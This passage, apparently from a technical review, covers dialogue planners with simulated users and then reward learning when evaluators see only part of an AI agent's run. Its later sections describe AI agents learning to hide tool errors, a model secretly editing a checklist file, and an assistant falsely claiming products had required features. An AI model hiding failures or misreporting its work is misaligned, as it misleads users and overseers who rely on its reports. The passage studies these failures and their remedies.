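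The customer has to wait while the planner searches. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Broaden your SCOPE! Efficient Multi-turn Conversation Planning for LLMs using Semantic Space*, cite an earlier dialogue planner that needed 740 seconds of search per turn. Their method, SCOPE, represents each conversation as a vector of numbers that captures its meaning. Small networks, trained once on recorded chats, predict how a reply and the user's answer will move this vector and what reward will follow. A language model still proposes the candidate replies, but the search generates no text.

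SCOPE earned more reward with one second of planning than ordinary tree search did with 70 seconds. The test conversations started from 100 opening messages and ran for five turns each, with a language model as the user. One reward was the length of the user's messages, as a sign of engagement, and the other was low harmfulness. Length is a doubtful goal for an airline assistant, because customers also write more when they have to repeat themselves.

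SCOPE's vectors may also lose facts that matter. Two offers that differ only in the date could have nearly the same meaning vector, although the customer will accept one and reject the other. The networks, trained on chats with other language models, predict the assistant's future replies as well as the user's. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't adapt to the assistant in use. The imagined conversations can therefore get the assistant's replies wrong even if users are separable.

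Several other projects search during training, so the finished assistant can reply at once:

- *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025) uses tree search to train the conversational model itself, where earlier work used it to plan dialogue acts.
- *Preference Tree Optimization* (2026) simulates several steps after each candidate reply and turns the scores into preference data.
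- *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026) searches over eight support strategies and trains on the search records.
- *From Myopic Selection to Long-Horizon Awareness* (2026) searches for the best language model to answer each turn, then trains a router to make that choice.

This removes the delay, but any mistakes in the simulated users become part of the trained model.

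### Anticipating a particular user

Different users can react very differently to the same plan. In *Simulating Before Planning*, He, Liao and colleagues (2025) first measured this with two existing dialogue planners. GPT-4o-mini played both the agent and the user, with 16 personas for persuading people to donate and 8 for emotional support. One planner persuaded 82.5% of compassionate users but only 35.0% of dismissive ones.

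UDP builds a user world model in two stages. First, a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a result step by step, infers the user's persona from the dialogue. Then a second network predicts how this user would react to each strategy. The planner chooses a strategy based on the dialogue, the persona and the predicted reactions. Training gradually concentrates on the most difficult personas.

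He et al. report consistent gains across personas. Their human annotators checked only whether simulated users stayed in character, with agreement rates of 85% to 100%. This doesn't show that real people with these traits would respond the same way. The realism of simulated users is also a problem for planners.

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Know You Before You Speak*, plan one step ahead with an explicit belief. Their counselling agent, PUMA, estimates how ready a client is to change a habit, using three stages. It then picks the action with the lowest value of

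G(a) = E[ H(s′ | o′, a) ] + E[ −log p_pref(o′) ]

The first term is how uncertain the counsellor would still be about the client's next state after hearing the client's answer o′. The second term is low when the predicted answer is one the counsellor would want to hear. A question can therefore be the best action even if it makes no immediate progress.

With Qwen3-8B, PUMA brought 75.9% of simulated clients to the final stage, compared with 52.0% for the best alternative. Removing either the planning rule or the world model's predictions lowered PUMA's rate to 62.1%. The 75.9% and 62.1% rates are consistent with a test of 29 clients, which would mean that removing either part changed the outcome for about four clients. PUMA's user model also consists of fixed prompts to a language model, so PUMA plans without learned dynamics.

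### Too many replies and too many turns

A chess position usually has a few dozen legal moves, while an agent with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁰⁰ possible messages of 20 tokens. Most are nonsense, but a planner still can't compare all the sensible ones. Even if it considers only five replies per turn and three possible answers to each, there are 50,625 possible conversations after four turns. At two seconds per exchange, simulating the full tree one exchange at a time would take about 30 hours.

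Planners therefore shrink the set of actions. Deep Dyna-Q chooses among codes, and *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (2026) first chooses a strategy and then writes a message that fits it. *Dialogue Action Tokens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trains a small planner to output 64 numbers that steer a frozen language model's next message. Shrinking the set makes learning easier, but the planner can't distinguish between messages that share a code or come from the same numbers. In the airline example, "make an offer" is a good strategy only if the message names the right flight.

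Errors in the model of the user also compound, as they do with simulated tools. If the model writes a faithful reply on 90% of turns and errors are independent, only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of ten-turn conversations will be faithful throughout. If errors are dependent, that share can range from zero, when every conversation contains exactly one error, to 90%, when all the errors fall in one conversation out of ten.

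PUMA correctly predicted the client's next stage 71.7% of the time on its main dataset and 53.2% of the time on a second one. If errors were independent, a model with 71.7% accuracy would get five predictions in a row right about 19% of the time. Stages are also much easier to predict than words.

Looking only a few turns ahead limits how much prediction error accumulates. If a model predicts each turn with 90% accuracy, it gets all four turns of a four-turn search right 66% of the time, and the agent can plan again after each real reply. SCOPE gained little from searching more than four turns ahead, perhaps because later turns mattered less or because the predictions had become unreliable. A planner can also tolerate errors that leave the ranking of the candidates unchanged, but a model that overestimates how readily the other person accepts one kind of offer can change the ranking.

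Compounding errors are less of a problem when an agent can learn exact rules. In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (Wang, Wu and Xu, 2025), a language model wrote down the rules of simple grid games from experience and used them to look one step ahead. It succeeded in 54% of Minesweeper games and 84% of games of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. In Minesweeper, it made little progress without the written rules. This approach is harder to apply to conversation because no short list of rules predicts what the next customer will say.

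### Rewards from another model

A planner that predicts the conversation correctly can still choose badly if the score is wrong. In He and colleagues' experiments, GPT-3.5 rated the dialogue ten times after each turn. An "agree" rating scored 1 and a "positive" rating 0.1, and the dialogue counted as a success if the average exceeded 0.6. Six "agree" ratings and four "positive" ones average 0.64, but five of each average 0.55, so one rating can decide the result.

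The dialogue also stops at the first success, so each check is another chance for the judge to end it by mistake. If the judge has an independent 3% chance of passing an unpersuaded user at each check, about 26% of dialogues that should fail after ten turns will count as successes. A planner that searches for high scores may raise this share by finding replies that lead to incorrect judgments.

Li and colleagues trained their planner on GPT-3.5's scores and tested it with GPT-4 as the judge. The steered Llama-2 model's social skills score rose from 3.24 to 3.59, slightly above the 3.53 of GPT-4 in the same role. The scores have uncertainties of about 0.13, so the lead over GPT-4 could be noise. Using a different judge makes it less likely that the gain came only from exploiting quirks in GPT-3.5's scoring, but the two models may make similar errors. Li and colleagues note that conclusions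 about conversations with people would require further testing.

Qwen3-32B, used as the judge, rated PUMA's counselling at 4.37 out of 5 and human counsellors' replies at 3.85. This could mean that PUMA counsels better than people, or that the judge is biased towards text written by a language model. The clients were simulated too, so the experiment can't show which.

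## Learning rewards from evaluators who see only part

A person who reads the airline assistant's messages but not its tool calls can't tell whether the booking changed. If the last call failed but the assistant claimed success, the person will believe the claim and reward the assistant for a change it never made.

Training on feedback can teach systems to exploit such false beliefs. Lang and Forré (2025) recount several cases in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. In an early OpenAI experiment, evaluators watching videos of a simulated robot hand sometimes rewarded the wrong behaviour because they thought the hand was grasping a ball when it was only in front of it. Wen and colleagues (2024) found that language models could mislead people with little time or expertise into thinking answers and programs were better than they were. In work by Denison and colleagues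 (2024), a model secretly edited a file so that a simulated evaluator would think a checklist was complete.

One proposed remedy is a belief model, which represents what the evaluator thinks the agent did, given what the evaluator saw. It differs from the beliefs that planners track, which are the agent's beliefs about the user. If developers know what evaluators believed, they can treat each rating as a judgment of the behaviour the evaluator thought occurred, rather than of what the agent actually did.

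### What a standard learner infers

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what happens without this correction. Let G(ξ) be the return function, which says how good a complete run ξ is. The evaluator sees only an observation O(ξ), such as a log, and gives each run ξ′ that might lie behind it a probability B(ξ′ | O(ξ)). The run then looks as good as the average over these possibilities:

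G_obs(ξ) = Σ_ξ′ B(ξ′ | O(ξ)) · G(ξ′)

A standard reward learner assumes that the evaluator saw the complete run. If a given run always produces the same observation, the learner will, with unlimited comparisons, learn G_obs instead of G, up to a constant. Training therefore maximises J_obs, the policy's average G_obs, instead of its true average return J.

In one of their examples, an agent installs a graphics driver and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards. The agent gets 1 point for installing the driver and 10 more for installing CUDA, but loses 5 if the CUDA installation fails. It can also suppress error messages so that a failure doesn't appear in the log. It loses 1 more point for a failure hidden this way. A log that doesn't mention CUDA could mean that the agent stopped after the driver or hid a failure. Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and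 the evaluator considers the two explanations equally likely.

| Policy after installing the driver | True average return (J) | Apparent average return (J_obs) |
|---|---|---|
| Try CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 |

A visible failure scores −4. A silent log scores −2, which is the average of 1 for stopping and −5 for a hidden failure. Training therefore favours hiding errors unless the evaluator gives a hidden failure a probability above 5/6 when the log is silent.

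Lang and colleagues define the overestimation error of a run as the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero. Ē⁺ and Ē⁻ are the averages of these errors over a policy's runs. They compare the policy with a reference policy, usually the truly best one, and name two failures:

- **Deceptive inflation** means that Ē⁺ and J_obs are both higher than for the reference policy.
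- **Overjustification** means that Ē⁻ and J are both lower than for the reference policy.

Hiding errors is deceptive inflation because it raises Ē⁺ from 0 to 1.5 and J_obs from 3.5 to 4.5. The definition does not require intent to deceive.

Overjustification occurs when an agent gives up too much reward to look good. Suppose CUDA installs only 10% of the time, so the best policy is to stop with 1 point. If the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure, stopping appears to the evaluator to be worth −4.4 points on average. Trying CUDA and logging the errors averages −2.5 points, and the evaluator sees it that way too, so the agent learns to do that, giving up 3.5 points to avoid suspicion. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting accounting for last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

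They prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever training prefers a worse policy π to the best policy π\*. The proof starts from an identity that holds for every policy:

J_obs(π) − J(π) = Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π)

Since π looks better than π\* but is worse, the left side is larger for π than for π\*, so π must have a higher Ē⁺ or a lower Ē⁻. The result classifies the ways training can go wrong, but it doesn't establish how often they occur or how much harm they do.

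### Correcting for known beliefs

A learner that knows B can search for a return function that explains the feedback, given the evaluator's beliefs. Lang and colleagues tested this on the CUDA task and on a similar task of installing Python and then NumPy, a Python library. With default logging, a successful NumPy installation leaves no trace, so it looks the same as stopping after Python. Verbose logging would show that it succeeded, but the evaluator dislikes the clutter. Installing NumPy adds 5 points, a failure subtracts 1, and the clutter subtracts 1.

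| Task | Chance of success | Belief after a silent log | Best policy | Standard learner | Learner that knows the beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% hidden failure | Try, log errors | Try, hide errors | Try, hide errors |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% hidden failure | Stop | Try, log errors | Stop |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% quiet success | Try, default logging | Stop | Try, default logging |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% quiet success | Try, default logging | Try, verbose logging | Try, default logging |

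The standard learner failed in all four cases, and modelling the evaluator's beliefs led to the best policy in three of them.

In the NumPy task, the correction works because the return is a sum of rewards for individual states. The learner can work out the value of stopping from other runs, whose logs are unambiguous. A silent log scores 4.5 points more than stopping if the evaluator is 90% sure of a quiet success, and 0.5 points more if the evaluator is only 10% sure. Dividing each difference by the evaluator's confidence gives the learner the same value, since 4.5 / 0.9 and 0.5 / 0.1 are both 5.

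The CUDA task does not allow this. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the feedback determines only an average of the values of the two kinds of success. A return function that gives an enormous value to success with errors suppressed fits the feedback as well as the true one does. This explains why the corrected learner still hid errors in one case. The same problem exists when success is unlikely, and Lang and colleagues attribute the correct result there to luck. So only the two NumPy results follow from the theory. In another of their examples, some return functions that fit the feedback lead to even worse policies than the standard learner's.

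These experiments used a simulated evaluator, and the corrected learner received the evaluator's exact beliefs and choice probabilities. With real people, a developer would have to estimate both. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the return function, but only when the feedback would otherwise determine that function completely.

### Features instead of whole runs

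People don't assign probabilities to every possible sequence of events behind a log. Lang and Forré therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, which are general properties of a run that the evaluator cares about. The vector λ(ξ) lists how strongly each feature is present in run ξ, ε(o) lists how strongly the evaluator believes each one is present after seeing observation o, and R lists the reward for each feature. The true return and the evaluator's feedback are then

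G(ξ) = ⟨λ(ξ), R⟩  and  G_O(o) = ⟨ε(o), R⟩

where the brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The learner knows λ, ε and the feedback, and has to find R.

Suppose an airline assistant's responses can have two features, "task done" and "error hidden", and the evaluator's true rewards for them are R = (1, −2). An honest report of failure has neither feature, so it scores 0.

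| What happened | λ | What the evaluator sees | ε | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The booking changed | (1, 0) | "Your flight is now on Saturday" | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The call failed and the assistant hid it | (0, 1) | "Your flight is now on Saturday" | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The call failed and the assistant hid it | (0, 1) | The same message and the tool log | (0, 1) | −2 |

If the evaluator never sees a tool log, every report produces the belief (1, 0) and a rating of 1. These ratings determine the reward for "task done", but no number of them can determine the reward for "error hidden". A reward of 5 for "error hidden" fits the ratings as well as −2 does, and it would train the assistant to hide its errors.

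One audited log fixes this. It produces the belief (0, 1) and a rating of −2, which is the missing reward. The learner can then value every hidden error at −2, including those the evaluator rated 1. In Lang and Forré's version of this example, the evaluator overlooks a vulnerability in one piece of code, and the reward for vulnerabilities remains unknown until the evaluator notices one in another piece.

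A standard learner would match the ratings to what actually happened, using λ where it should use ε. Without audits, it would conclude that hiding an error is worth 1. If the evaluator saw the tool log for 10% of hidden errors, hidden errors would get an average rating of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7, so hiding an error would still look better than admitting it. The belief model avoids this mistake, but someone or something has to read the full record and compute λ, so that hidden errors are recognised even in unaudited runs.

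Lang and Forré call the remaining uncertainty the ambiguity. It is the set of changes in G that result from changes to R that leave all the ratings the same. A belief model is complete if this set contains only zero. This is guaranteed if every λ(ξ) is a weighted sum of the beliefs ε(o) that the evaluator actually forms. Without audits, the assistant's model is incomplete because (0, 1) is not a multiple of (1, 0).

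Even with a complete model, reward estimates can be sensitive to errors. Suppose an oddly worded message makes the evaluator slightly suspicious, with a belief of (0.9, 0.1) and a rating of 0.7. The developer can then calculate the reward for hiding errors without an audit, as (0.7 − 0.9) / 0.1 = −2. But an error of 0.1 in the rating would shift this estimate by 1, and if the developer instead assumed a belief of (0.7, 0.3), the estimate would be zero.

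Human feedback usually consists of comparisons, which determine scores only up to a constant. If the evaluator compares successes only with audited hidden errors, rewards of 4 for a success and 1 for a hidden error fit as well as 1 and −2, because both pairs differ by 3. Under the first pair, hiding an error scores 1 and admitting it scores 0. Comparisons that include honest failures would rule out that pair. Lang and Forré's guarantee for comparisons requires the feature strengths to add up to the same total in every run, and here they don't.

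### Covering an unknown belief model

No developer knows exactly which features an evaluator has in mind, so Lang and Forré use a notion they call covering to relax the requirement of knowing them exactly. One belief model covers another if it can represent every combination of a return function and feedback that the other can. If a model is complete and covers the evaluator's true model, any R that fits the feedback gives the correct return function.

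For example, a developer might list hidden payment errors and hidden booking errors separately, while the evaluator cares only whether the assistant hid an error. The developer's model covers the evaluator's because it can give both kinds of error the same reward. But it may need an audited log of each kind to become complete, unless the developer requires the two rewards to be equal from the start. Using a single feature for both kinds when the evaluator minds hidden payment errors more is a worse mistake, because the model then can't represent the true return function.

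Lang and Forré show the value of such restrictions in a small grid where a hand should press a button and the evaluator sees the scene only from below. The feedback leaves some ambiguity if the learner allows different rewards for mirror-image positions, but requiring those rewards to be equal removes it.

### What a language agent would need

A belief model consists of the possible runs, what the evaluator sees and what the evaluator believes. Separable dynamics matter mainly for the beliefs.

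| Ingredient | For the airline assistant | Does it need separable dynamics? |
|---|---|---|
| The possible runs | Complete transcripts plus the true state of the database | No. The theory uses only which runs can occur, not their probabilities, but the set must include runs that a new policy makes possible. |
| What the evaluator sees | The customer's and assistant's messages, and sometimes a tool log | No. It needs a rule for what each run reveals, and that rule must stay the same during training. |
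| What the evaluator believes | How likely it is that the booking changed or the assistant hid an error | Not if the developer measures beliefs directly. Computing them with Bayes' rule requires the environment's probabilities and the policy the evaluator expects. If the dynamics depend on the policy, they have to be known for each expected policy. |

For text, there are far too many possible runs to list, so a practical method has to rely on features. The rule for what the evaluator sees is easier to specify, because the harness can record exactly which text it showed them.

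The evaluator's beliefs are harder to specify because the assistant writes much of what the evaluator reads. Lang and colleagues set aside systems that tell people the outcomes of the systems' own actions, and assume that observations depend only on the environment's state. When the airline assistant writes "Your flight is now on Saturday", the message is both an action and the evaluator's main evidence. Including the assistant's messages in the state formally makes this assumption hold. But what an evaluator concludes from a message also depends on how much they trust the assistant.

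### Beliefs that change during training

Suppose the tool call succeeds 80% of the time, and the assistant hides a failure with probability h. A well-informed evaluator who reads a success message should believe that it hides an error with probability

q = 0.2h / (0.8 + 0.2h)

When h rises from 0.1 to 1, q rises from about 2.4% to 20%. With the earlier rewards, the message's rating is 1 − 3q, so it falls from 0.93 to 0.40 as the assistant becomes less honest, even though the tool, the customer and the words of the message stay the same.

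A belief model from early in training can therefore become misleading. Suppose evaluators are suspicious at first, with q at 20%. As they come to trust the assistant, q falls to 2.4% and their rating of success messages rises to 0.93. If the learner still assumes 20%, it solves 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × R_hidden = 0.93 and gets R_hidden ≈ 0.6. It would conclude that the evaluators like hidden errors, although only their beliefs have changed.

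Lang and colleagues consider an ideal case in which the evaluator knows the policy and the environment's dynamics and reasons perfectly. They prove that the policy's apparent value, J_obs, then equals its true value, J. They call these assumptions unrealistic.

Even in this ideal case, ordinary training could go wrong. The assistant's true average return is 0.8 − 0.4h, which is highest when it never hides an error. But a success message always scores at least 0.4, while an honest report of failure scores 0. A learner that treats the current ratings as fixed will keep raising h until the assistant hides every failure, and its return will fall from 0.8 to 0.4. The learner does not account for evaluators trusting all success messages less as h rises. Mandal and colleagues' learner had the same problem when it treated rewards as fixed although they depended on its policy.

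A developer can also learn the reward for a hidden error from how ratings change as evaluators' beliefs change. A rating of 0.93 at q = 2.4% and a rating of 0.40 at q = 20% lie on the line 1 − 3q. At q = 100%, this line gives −2, the correct reward for a hidden error, without any audit. This works only if the developer knows q at both times. The developer could estimate q by asking evaluators, with each rating, how likely they think it is that the assistant hid something.

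### Using a language model's representations

Lang and Forré propose using a capable language model so that nobody has to write the features down. The method has four steps:

1. The model reads a complete run, and its internal activations serve as λ(ξ).
2. A version of the model with the evaluator's limitations reads what the evaluator saw, and its activations serve as ε(o).
3. The learner finds a reward vector R for which ⟨ε(o), R⟩ matches the human ratings.
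4. The same R scores complete runs through ⟨λ(ξ), R⟩, and reinforcement learning trains the policy on these scores.

By the covering result, this works if a single linear map turns the activations from both versions into the evaluator's features and beliefs, and if the resulting model is complete. Lang and Forré cite research that found human concepts as linear directions in language models' activations. They consider the second step the most speculative because it requires imitating a person's blind spots, and they suggest three ways to do it.

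The same model can be given only the text that the evaluator saw. This could work when the evaluator lacks information, such as the output of a failed tool call. It would not work if the evaluator saw the output but misunderstood it, or if the model could infer the failure from clues that a person would miss.

Developers can prompt or fine-tune the model to think like a typical human evaluator. But a model can write what a mistaken person would write while its activations still represent the truth. Researchers have sometimes read the truth from a model's activations when its output was false. Lang and Forré also cite more encouraging evidence from a model trained to predict people's behaviour in experiments, whose activations could help predict human brain activity during the same tasks.

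**Using an earlier checkpoint.** A version from earlier in training is less capable, so it might miss the same things as a person, but the two don't necessarily make the same mistakes. The reward vector also has to work on both versions' activations, which may have changed during training.

Audits are still needed because the model can be complete only if evaluators notice each kind of bad behaviour at least some of the time. If no evaluator has ever recognised a certain trick, the ratings contain no information about how bad evaluators would consider it.

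Hiding the same text from the reward model would be fairly easy to test, because it differs from standard reward learning in only one way. During training on the ratings, the reward model receives only what the evaluator read, and it receives complete runs only afterwards. Lang and Forré suggest starting with simulated evaluators whose features and beliefs are known. They report no experiments, and nobody seems to have published a test of the proposal on a language model since.

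### Feedback after the outcome

Developers can correct an evaluator's false belief before asking for feedback, instead of modelling it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does this by showing evaluators a simulated outcome. In its main task, an assistant advises a customer choosing among three products. Only the assistant can see a table of each product's features. The true utility is −1 if the customer buys a product that lacks a required feature and 0 if they buy nothing. For a suitable purchase, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

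The researchers used Llama-3.1-70B as the simulated customer and evaluator. When it compared conversations immediately after they ended, training raised the assistant's satisfaction ratings but pushed true utility below zero. In one example, the trained assistant falsely claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer needed. When the evaluator learned whether the purchase met the requirement before comparing the conversations, satisfaction and utility rose together.

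They then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement.

| Assistant trained on | Rating before outcome (1 to 5) | Rating after outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
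| Feedback after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People's immediate ratings were almost the same for both assistants, although one was much more useful. Collecting more of these ratings would not have helped a standard learner choose between them. The study has the usual limits of assigned tasks, since the researchers gave participants their requirements and a few fixed questions with prewritten answers to choose from. Still, it is direct evidence that training on what evaluators believe can produce an assistant that misleads people.

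Outcomes are harder to simulate for an agent that uses tools. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator removes the incentive to mislead, as long as the assistant's claims can't influence it. They therefore suggest leaving the conversation out of the simulator's input. In the shopping task, the product table supplies the facts. An airline simulator would need the tool outputs to determine whether the booking changed, but not the assistant's description of them. If its input included the whole transcript, it might treat a false success message as fact and show the evaluator a confirmed Saturday flight.

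*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) includes belief misalignment among its measures of dialogue and uses multi-turn reinforcement learning to make language models less deceptive. This is closer to a practical use of beliefs than the terminal examples, but it does not test whether a belief model can recover an evaluator's rewards from mistaken ratings.

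Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* that someone has to specify the belief states by hand, and that these don't transfer to open-ended tasks. They instead train a monitor to find deception in the complete run, and they penalise the agent when a separate verifier confirms it. Lang and Forré's method also needs a system that can interpret the complete run, so a developer who has such a system could use it directly as a monitor. A belief model would add an estimate of how much evaluators mind each kind of hidden error, which matters when the agent has to weigh honesty against other goals.
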